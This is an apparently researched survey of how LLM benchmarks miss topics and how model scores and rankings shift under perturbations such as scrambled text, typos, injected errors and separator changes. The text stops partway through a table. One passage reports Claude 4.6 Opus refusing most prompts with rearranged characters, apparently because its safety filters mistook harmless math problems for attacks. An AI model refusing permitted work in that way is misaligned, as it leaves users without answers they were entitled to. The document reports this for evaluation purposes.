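Someone choosing a model usually cares more about one task than about 45,000 concepts. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search engine that finds benchmark items relevant to a user's task, drawing on about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user describes the task, such as making charts for a research paper. A language model writes three example test questions for it, and the program retrieves the benchmark items with the most similar embeddings. Another language model then removes items clearly off topic. Searching with the invented examples worked better than searching with the description alone, probably because the examples look more like benchmark items.

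Ten practitioners rated the results as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). For about 20 uses that practitioners had suggested, the raters' average was 0.70, close to the judging model's 0.67. For uses that matched existing benchmarks, the raters' average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. The raters often disagreed, mostly about whether an item was fully or partly relevant.

Diddee and colleagues looked for gaps by changing one detail of a task at a time. When the task was to "write a function in" a given programming language, the judging model rated 87% of the retrieved items relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. These are shares of the search results, so they don't show how many tasks the database contains for each language. But a low share suggests that the search quickly ran out of suitable items. A simple word-matching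 search showed the same trends, which makes it less likely that the embeddings caused them.

Finding enough relevant items doesn't show what they measure. For each of several uses, Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models twice, once on retrieved items and once on an established benchmark. The two rankings agreed well for some uses but were partly reversed for others, even after the researchers allowed for the small number of items. On Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on items that require models to continue a text. The researchers attribute such reversals to different formats or scoring rules, different ideas of what a skill includes, and the difference between recalling a fact and applying it.

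### What each list leaves out

All four methods can find a gap only if their source contains some trace of the missing subject.

| Method | Source of the list | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Topic clusters | Terms in a document collection, grouped by an embedding model | Topics that no document mentions |
| Chunk coverage | Passages in a collection | Questions that the passages don't answer |
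| Competency Gaps | Concepts in one model's activations | Subjects for which the autoencoder has no concept |
| BenchBrowser | A user's description and 70,000 benchmark items | Needs that the user didn't mention, and items outside the database |

A gap in the source can also look like a weakness in the models. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checks whether the legal citations that models produce appear in a reference collection. The first collection held few citations from family and labour law, so the models seemed weakest in those fields. With a fuller collection, the differences between fields almost disappeared. The models' perfect score in constitutional law had been meaningless, because the first collection contained no constitutional citations and the program accepted every one the models produced.

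The methods can also disagree about the same texts. *Less is Enough* (2026) notes that clusters of embeddings are only a rough substitute for an autoencoder's concepts, since a text can reach a cluster without activating every concept in it. If two lists made by different methods both show a gap, the gap is less likely to be an artifact of one embedding or one dictionary. But both lists could share a blind spot, for example if the embedding model and the language model were trained on the same web text.

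A benchmark for a topic also helps only if someone has run it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted benchmarks into 38 business domains and found that few models had results on the specialist benchmarks, particularly those for regulation and finance. When results are missing, a bank choosing a model for compliance work has to run the benchmark itself.

The refund shop faces a similar problem with its help pages. Suppose customers keep asking whether they can return a gift without a receipt, and no page answers this. The shop's tests could reach 100% chunk coverage and touch every topic cluster without including that question. Its testers would find the question by reading last month's messages.

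## How far do current models' scores fall under stress, and why?

A gap in a benchmark matters most if models do worse on whatever it leaves out. Much of the early evidence that they do came from mathematics, where testers can alter a known problem and calculate the new answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of GSM8K's school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had experts edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. A simple edit leaves the method of solution intact, while a hard edit changes the problem so that the old method no longer works. These are some of the scores, in percent:

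| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple edits are closer to those in GSM-Symbolic, and by early 2025 they barely lowered the strongest models' scores. The hard edits lowered every model's score, but they were also designed to require harder mathematics.

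GSM-Symbolic's conclusion has since weakened, even for the models it tested. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. The test used only 100 underlying questions, so it may have missed small drops in some of the other twelve models. All 20 are open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither the original result nor the rerun is much evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

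### The same problem written in thirteen ways

For newer models, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, published a much stranger test in April 2026. They took the AIME mathematics exams of 2024 and 2025 and rewrote every problem in 13 ways without changing its numbers, logic or answer:

- Three rewrites change words, for example by inserting "not not" before an adjective or defining "most" to mean "least".
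- Three mix the problem with another one, alternating lines, words or single characters.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word.
- Four lay the text out on a grid, for instance running down one column and up the next.

The prompt explains how to recover the original text for every rewrite except the "not not" one. The researchers collected eight answers per problem from each of three closed models and 16 from each of five open ones. Among the closed models, average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. For two of the open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, it fell by 47% and 53%.

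From the averages alone, Claude looks as fragile as a 7-billion-parameter model. But when Golikov and colleagues read its outputs, they found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged characters. They suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. The score combines two quantities:

score = share of prompts answered × accuracy on those answered

A model that answers 45% of the prompts and gets 95% of those right scores 43%. That is still a failure for someone who needed the answers, but the score is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. The 95% can also overstate that ability if the model answers mainly the easier prompts.

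The open models' scores also fell for more than one reason. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On text written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right, so many of its answers probably reached the limit. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column layout and got 1% right, so the limit is unlikely to be the main cause of that score.

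A model might also decode the problem correctly and then solve it badly because of the text it has just produced. To test this, the researchers gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on the last problem than when it was given alone, while the closed models held up better. Long preliminary work can therefore lower accuracy even without scrambling. While solving the last problem, the open models examined still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and late layers to the earlier problems, but this does not prove that the attention caused the mistakes.

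### Typing errors, with and without extended reasoning

Customers are more likely to mistype than to write in zigzags. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words by either replacing one character with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with extended reasoning switched off and then set to high. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after keyboard errors.

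| Dataset | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 88 → 77 | 89 → 70 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 95 → 79 | 91 → 83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 83 → 77 | 86 → 63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97 → 93 | 96 → 87 |
| Average | 90.8 → 81.5 | 90.5 → 75.8 |

Zhu and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage. On the mistyped questions, the model got 326 of 400 right without reasoning and 303 with it. HellaSwag accounts for 14 of the 23 answers lost, and reasoning helped on PIQA. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, lost only about one point on BoolQ and GSM8K from the same kind of error.

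Some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered question. A typing error in a word usually leaves the meaning clear, but swapping two digits can turn 48 into 84, while the answer key still expects the answer for 48. Among GSM8K questions that four small open models had first answered correctly, 77% were answered wrong after a letter-swapping program altered a number, compared with 33% when it altered only other text. Wan and Wang avoided this problem in M3-Test by leaving digits unchanged. The 33% error rate suggests that spelling errors do confuse small models, but the overall drop on GSM8K overstates how much.

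### Errors that arrive partway through a task

A model that works in several steps can also receive bad information partway through a task. *Fragile Thoughts* (March 2026) inserted a mathematical error into reasoning steps that a model then had to continue. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B and 56% for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

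*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found much larger falls over longer tasks. The researchers divided 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They ran eight models three times on an undisturbed version of each task and on versions with one disturbance. The 13 kinds of disturbance include an unfamiliar technical term and a claim that a correlation proves a cause. The table gives the fall in the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

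| Where the disturbance enters | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 11.9 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Evidence | 24.7 | 15.4 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reasoning | 53.2 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Conclusion | 28.0 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 31.5 |

The agents usually kept working as if the evidence had not been disturbed. Disturbed evidence lowered the share of tasks completed correctly by 22 percentage points, but lowered the share of turns that moved the task forward by only one. When the disturbance was a false citation, 74% of the failures appeared only after at least two further turns. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 83% were still present at the end.

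These falls combine the effects of different kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances remove a condition that the solution needs or alter the data, but the test still counts the original answer as correct. An agent that calculates correctly from altered data is therefore marked wrong, although a careful scientist might have noticed the problem. Scores fall far less when the disturbance keeps all the information. Replacing technical terms with equivalents lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points early in a task and 9.6 late in it, and changing units lowered them by 3.7 and 10.9.

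The scoring is also strict. Lyu and colleagues count a task as correct only if both a judging model (Claude Opus 5, itself one of the eight) and the human graders agree that the final answer is right and the whole method is valid. The graders did not know which version they were reading, but disturbed transcripts may be harder to judge, which would produce more disagreements and enlarge the measured fall. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 lost 53 points here when GPT-5.2 lost only 7 in *Fragile Thoughts*. The longer tasks also give an early mistake more chances to cause later errors.

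### Predicting which solved problems will break

Averages don't tell a tester which correct answers to distrust. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tried to predict this in November for a public competition. The organisers take problems that a model always answers correctly, rewrite them in up to seven ways, and calculate

largest fall = max over the kinds of rewrite of (original accuracy − accuracy on the rewrite)

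A problem counts as robust for that model if the largest fall is at most 0.10, and as fragile if it is at least 0.25.

The researchers guessed that models would hold up better on easier problems. They measured difficulty by how many tokens one model, Qwen3.5-4B, needed to solve each of 497 other olympiad problems, then fitted a simple formula to estimate this token count from a model's hidden states as it reads a problem. The formula correctly predicted robustness for 28 of 34 pairs of model and problem, compared with 24 for a rule based on the problem's length and 18 for giving every problem the same label for a given model. However, the researchers had noticed the link between difficulty and fragility in those same 34 pairs. On the competition's hidden cases, the formula got 10 of 14 right, one more than constant guesses did. On a set of problems from MATH, harder problems were instead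 more robust.

The reversal probably comes from the rewrites. In the competition, the rewrite that most often decided the label added a premise that conflicts with the original ones, so a model should answer that the problem can't be solved. That estimate is based on only seven problems, but a separate check is consistent with it. Skywork, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 274 answers to contradictory versions of problems from another exam. It never pointed out the contradiction, and 44% of its answers matched the original problem's answer. The competition therefore largely measures whether models check a problem's premises, which is a different skill from coping with new wording.

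*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found a similar split in August using GSM-Symbolic's 100 problems. It tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger ones handled paraphrases, misspellings and format changes well. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, but they reliably declined to answer those missing essential information.

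Taking the largest of several falls in score also makes the result more sensitive to chance. Suppose a model gets a problem right 90% of the time however it is worded, but happened to get every attempt at the original wording right. If the testers try each of seven rewrites 20 times, the probability that the score on at least one rewrite is lower by 0.25 or more is 27%. With only four tries per rewrite, it is 95%.

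### Results on the newest models

Golikov, Zhu, Lyu and their colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and evidence on that generation is still sparse. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a November benchmark that measures how low a model's reliability can go, reports several scores for each model. The best is 100% for all the models below, so the lowest is more informative:

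| Model | Lowest score, low effort | Lowest score, highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 49.7% |

The margins of error are four to eight points. The lowest score at the highest effort rose by 24 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. More effort also helped every model in the table, and the gain was clear for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is another reason to doubt that reasoning generally makes models more fragile.

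Agents still have trouble. *AgentPerturb* (2026), from October, ran ten frontier models from seven companies on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with 12 disturbed versions of every task. All ten lost performance on both. The loss is relative to the undisturbed score *C*, so with a disturbed score of *P* it is

100 × (*C* − *P*) ÷ *C*

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one benchmark without disturbances, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when disturbances were added. Differences like this can change how models rank. Each comparison changes only one thing, but an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even when nothing changes, so with 25 tasks, some of the difference could be due to chance.

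### Six causes of a fall, and how to tell them apart

A lower score on altered inputs has at least six possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Alter both public and unseen items in the same way | Only the public items' scores fall |
| Lost information | Show people only the altered text, or protect numbers and other facts that appear once | People can't find the answer either, or the fall disappears |
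| Harder problem | Compare with unaltered problems of the same difficulty | The model does equally badly on those |
| Refusal or unfinished answer | Count these separately and raise the length limit | Accuracy on completed answers hardly changes |
| Token handling | Add the same number of tokens in correctly spelled words | The padding does no harm |
| Chance | Run the originals again and compare problem by problem | The originals change from right to wrong about as often |

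MetaMath 13B, a small mathematics model, shows a clear case of memorisation on MATH-Perturb. Of the benchmark's 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. After simple edits to the problems, MetaMath's score fell from 32% to 7% on the training problems but rose from 5% to 8% on the test problems. If the edits had only made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen. o1-mini's score hardly changed on the training problems (94% before the edits and 93% after) and rose slightly on the test problems.

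To separate larger numbers from new wording, Długosz and colleagues measured how many digits a question contains:

γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*, over all whole numbers *n* written in figures

A question with the numbers 12 and 5 has a γ of 1.8, and one with 120 and 50 has 3.8, so each extra digit adds about one. They then fitted

log-odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × (1 for a new version, 0 for an original) + *c* × γ + *u*

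where *u* is the difficulty of the underlying question. If *b* is close to zero once γ is in the formula, larger numbers explain the fall. Including *u* keeps the 50 versions of one question from counting as 50 independent tests. The researchers also had models write a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the fall then disappeared, which suggests that it could set up the new problems but not calculate the answers.

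The effect of token handling is harder to isolate. A model may read "refund" as one token but "refnud" as several unfamiliar pieces. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K questions, comparing keyboard errors with padding of the same length. The model got 69.4% right on the originals, 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors. Swapped letters split words just as much as keyboard errors, but the model still got 68.2% right. Over a larger set of 4,160 answers, mistakes were more likely when more words had been split. But for Llama 3.3 70B, errors typical of scanned text split more words than swapped letters did and lowered its score much less. Zhu and colleagues think the model had already seen the fragments that scanning errors produce. Swapped digits could also explain some of the difference.

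The refund shop could do most of this sorting by reading answers. Suppose its assistant gets 92 of 100 messages right, and 78 after a program swaps letters and digits in some of the words. Sixteen answers go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole fall. The testers read the sixteen wrong answers and find that in five, the assistant asked the customer to write the message again. In four, the program had changed "12 days" to "21 days" for an opened item, and the assistant correctly refused the refund. In three, the assistant also gets the original message wrong when the testers send it again. Only in the remaining four did the assistant misread a misspelled message. The shop can change the assistant's instructions to deal with the five requests to rewrite, but it should correct the test for the four messages with altered numbers.

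## When do stress tests rank models differently from standard benchmarks?

If a stress test lowered every assistant's score by ten points, the refund shop would still choose the same one. The order changes only when some models lose more points than others, as happened in AgentPerturb. To judge how often this happens, testers need to measure how far two rankings differ and know how much rankings differ by chance.

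### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two orderings of the same models pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a standard benchmark ranks six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and a stress test swaps C and D. Of the 15 pairs of models, 14 keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's τ is (14 − 1) ÷ 15, or 0.87. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and fully reversed rankings give −1. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2, here 93%.

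Many papers use Spearman's rank correlation instead. It depends on how many places, *d*, each of the *n* models moves:

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If two neighboring models in a ranking of six swap places, the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.87 and the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Both measures give the same value whether the swap is at the top or the bottom, although a buyer cares much more about the top.

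### How much reordering comes from chance

A model with a true accuracy of 80% will rarely score exactly 80% on 1,000 questions. The standard error, or typical sampling error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), about 1.3 points. If a second model's true accuracy is 81% and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 1.8 points, and the weaker model scores higher on about 29% of such tests. Two tests drawn from the same population of questions would therefore rank the models differently about 41% of the time, even if neither were a stress test.

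A paired comparison is more precise when the models tend to fail on the same questions. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

standard error of the lead ≈ √(questions only A gets right + questions only B gets right) ÷ all questions

Suppose model A answers 810 questions correctly and model B answers 800. If only A is right on 162 questions and only B on 152, a lead of this size would arise by chance about 61% of the time. If only A is right on 12 and only B on 2, the same lead would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. These probabilities come from McNemar's test.

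To show that a perturbation reversed the ranking of two models, the tester also has to compare how much each model changed. Suppose the perturbation makes model A lose 60 correct answers and gain 20, while model B loses 40 and gains 20. A's lead of 10 answers becomes a deficit of 10. If these changes all fall on different questions, the standard error of the 20-answer swing is about 12 answers, so chance would produce a swing this large about 9% of the time. This is modest evidence that the ranking would reverse again on new questions.

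Another way to allow for chance is to shuffle the results. *Read and Ignore* (2026) observed ten models working as agents in a bare test environment and in four public-service scenarios. The researchers shuffled the environment labels on each model's runs 10,000 times to estimate how much its behaviour would appear to change by chance. The share of runs in which a model read files beyond the introductory ones changed by 10.3 points on average, while 95% of the shuffles gave 3.1 points or less. The ranking of models by that share hardly carried over to the scenarios (Spearman correlation 0.19), but the ranking by how often they produced work mostly did (0.79). These rankings measure behaviour, not accuracy, but they show that the same change of setting can preserve one ranking and upset another.

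### Brittlebench: fifteen edits that should not matter

The broadest recent test of rankings under small edits comes from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 perturbations to popular benchmarks. They fall into four groups:

- Six change words or spacing: typing errors, deleted common words, split words, merged words, extra spaces between characters, and spaces around punctuation.
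- Three pad the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end.
- Three add text, namely a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Three paraphrase the question by changing its vocabulary, its grammar or anything the paraphrasing model likes.

Some of these are severe. One gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error by default, whereas Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words in their test.

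An edit counted as meaning-preserving if the answer key still held and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits. It flagged five failures, so they put the preservation rate at 99.8%. But on a smaller sample labelled by human experts, GPT-5's labels matched theirs in only 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 passed nearly every edit, most of the mismatches were probably edits that the experts thought had damaged the question, and the true failure rate for these four edits could be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. The researchers kept typing errors out of equations, which avoids the problem of swapped digits.

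The next table shows average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percent, for the six open-weight models in the ranking analysis.

| Model | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
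| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

Typing errors lower every model's score by 7 to 9 points and don't change their ranking. Quotation marks lower Qwen 8B's score more than twice as much as Qwen 4B's, so those two switch places. Paraphrasing hardly changes most scores, but the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were less than two points apart, so they switch places when one of them gains slightly.

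The paper's headline figure of about 21% comes from the largest drop in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen 8B's score by 27 points. In the same setting, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 10.7%, far below what guessing would get on most multiple-choice tests. It probably often failed to give its answer in the required form, which is a different fault from not knowing the answer.

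### What "63% of cases" means

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the order of the six models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order, so it is much higher than the chance that a given pair reverses. A ranking of six models has five neighbouring pairs. If each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping, at least one would swap in 63% of cases (1 − 0.82⁵).

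The rank correlations are more informative. These are Spearman values, averaged over the tasks:

| Perturbation | No examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typing errors | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Quotation marks | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks | 0.63 | 0.74 |

If the top model of six fell to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, the correlation would be 0.66. Padding a prompt with line breaks reorders the models about that much on a typical task, while most other edits reorder them much less.

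The order of the models is even more stable when scores are averaged over benchmarks, because differences specific to one benchmark partly cancel out. In the paper's detailed results for prompts without examples, nine of the 15 perturbations leave the order of the six averages unchanged, and the other six each swap one neighbouring pair. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not part of the 63% figure, led GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting by 4.7 points on the originals and stayed ahead under all 15 perturbations.

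Larger reversals also occur. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Qwen 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 11 points, but with padding it trailed by 29. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 48% to 2% and Qwen 32B's from 37% to 1%, because the models copied the broken words into their code and it no longer ran. Llama still ranked higher, but a one-point gap between scores near zero is too small to justify choosing one model over the other for programming.

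### Separating hard questions from awkward wording

Brittlebench also divides the variation in a model's results into two parts. Write *Y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *pᵢ* be the share of wordings of question *i* that the model gets right. Then

variance of *Y* = variance of *pᵢ* across questions + average of *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)

The variance in a model's scores comes partly from item difficulty, meaning that the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, and partly from sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers four questions, getting two right in every wording, one in half the wordings and one in none. Item difficulty contributes a variance of 0.172 and wording contributes 0.0625, so wording accounts for 27% of the total.

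Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so these figures also include variance from answers that would have changed on a second try with the same wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat them as upper bounds. More drastic edits would also raise the figures.

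A model can be accurate even when wording accounts for a high share of its variance. If it gets every question right in 90% of its wordings, the questions don't vary in difficulty, so wording accounts for 100% of the variance. A high share also doesn't mean that rankings are unstable, since every model might be equally sensitive to wording. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss under three of the word-level edits only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

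### Synonyms, grammar and 23 models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks and found that rankings stayed much steadier on one than on the other two when the items were reworded. The benchmarks were MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; SQuAD, where a model finds an answer in a passage; and AMEGA, which scores free-form medical answers against clinical guidelines. A language model rewrote each item in two ways, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by keeping the words but changing the grammar, for instance from active to passive.

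| Change | Measure | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Kendall's τ | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Synonyms | Lower end of 95% interval | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Grammar | Kendall's τ | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Grammar | Lower end of 95% interval | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means that about 16 did. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. Some moves were large, such as GPT-4.1 Nano's fall from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after synonym changes.

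Small tests and closely spaced scores may explain more of the reordering than task complexity does, since they would produce more reordering even on simple tasks. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, compared with 3.4 points on SQuAD, yet the MMLU ranking barely changed. The MMLU test had 15,858 questions, so the standard error of an 80% score was only 0.3 points. The SQuAD sample had 1,000 questions and AMEGA had 135. On SQuAD, seven of the 23 models were also within two points of each other, on a score that gives credit for partly correct answers.

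Changes in wording can lower MMLU scores substantially yet preserve most of the ranking when similar models lose about the same amount. In Brittlebench, wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU. In Kostić and colleagues' study, four models that had scored between 80.0% and 80.7% on MMLU each lost between 8.3 and 9.4 points after synonym changes.

Some of that loss probably comes from rewording that changed what the questions test. In one published example, "Hierarchy of needs", Abraham Maslow's psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions said to keep technical terms. A student who knows the theory might still choose it, but the question now partly tests whether they can recognise it under an unfamiliar name.

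### One character between the examples

Many benchmarks give a model several solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples. They tried 30, including commas, line breaks and hash signs. On MMLU, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, they could rank any of the three models first.

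A careless or dishonest tester could therefore determine which model ranks first, but this result doesn't show how often an ordinary choice of separator would change the order. One bad separator can also account for much of the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores. GPT-4o ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@", but its average was 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so its lowest score was about four standard deviations below the average.

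Larger models were also sensitive to the character used to separate examples in the prompt. On a test of everyday knowledge, the gap between separators was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 for the 8B version. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, and in one case raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points. When the prompt didn't name it, line breaks and exclamation marks worked well. Testers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the separator before they see any scores and checking whether the models rank in the same order with a second separator.

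### When scores rise together

All these edits leave the underlying questions the same. If the population of inputs changes, rankings might be expected to vary more, but early evidence from image models suggested the opposite. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on ordinary held-out images and on images from a shifted source. Scores on the second test were usually lower, but they followed a rising straight line:

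Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + *b*

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.4, a model with 90% reference accuracy gets 77% on the shifted test, and one with 80% gets 64%. If *a* is positive and every model lies exactly on the line, both tests rank the models in the same order.

For a new set of images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark, the line relating models' accuracy on the original data to their accuracy on the new data explained 99.5% of the variation between models (R² = 0.995). For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%. Tissue slides from a new hospital were an exception, as models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new ones.

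Even an excellent fit can say little about models with similar scores. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* points across the models, and each shifted score strays from the line by a typical amount *e*. If the line has a slope of 1, then

R² = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 10 and *e* = 1, R² is 0.99. R² falls to 0.5 if a buyer compares only a few strong models, with *s* = 1 and the same *e*. Miller and colleagues' testbed ranged from simple classical methods to modern networks, so many of their models differed widely in performance. Their results are good evidence that a much better model usually stays better, but they tell us little about the order of the top three.

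### Predicting the line without an answer key

Some language models also fall on such a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on passages from sources such as Reddit and Amazon reviews. Models with different pretraining data fell on the same line. The same happened when models were trained on one inference dataset and tested on another.

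Plotting this line normally requires graded answers from the new population. The researchers used a related pattern, called agreement on the line, to avoid that. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, which a program can count without knowing which answers are right. The method has four steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the reference inputs and on the shifted inputs.
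2. Fit a line to these agreement rates, using the probit scale. If the fit is poor, stop, because accuracy probably doesn't follow a line either.
3. Take the slope and intercept of the agreement line as estimates of *a* and *b*.
4. Apply them to each model's reference accuracy.

This method's average relative error ranged from 0.4% to 6.6% across the six shifted language tests. Some methods based on the models' own confidence were off by more than 30%. However, when the researchers fine-tuned one model several times, agreement matched accuracy reliably only if each copy started with a different random final layer. The method also failed for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on the task, so it is of little use to a company that rents several frontier models.

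These four steps also cannot predict a change in ranking. Because the fitted line slopes upward, the estimates always rank models in the same order as the reference test. A poor fit in the second step is the only sign that the order may change.

### When a cue reverses

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the reference data without being a reason for it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an image model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the presence of chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis, so the model could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

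Suppose the shop's home customers usually quote an order number when they qualify for a refund and leave it out when they don't. Saying yes whenever a message contains an order number would be right for 90% of home messages. An assistant uses this cue for a share *w* of messages and works out the rest from the policy, with accuracy *c*. If the cue is right with probability *q*, then

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × *c* + *w* × *q*

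Three assistants each apply the policy with 80% accuracy but rely on the cue to different degrees. The table gives their accuracy in the home market and in three foreign markets where the cue is less reliable.

| Assistant | Messages answered from the cue | Home: cue right 90% | Cue right 85% | Cue right 75% | Cue right 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 86.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| B | 30% | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 65.0 |
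| C | 10% | 81.0 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 |

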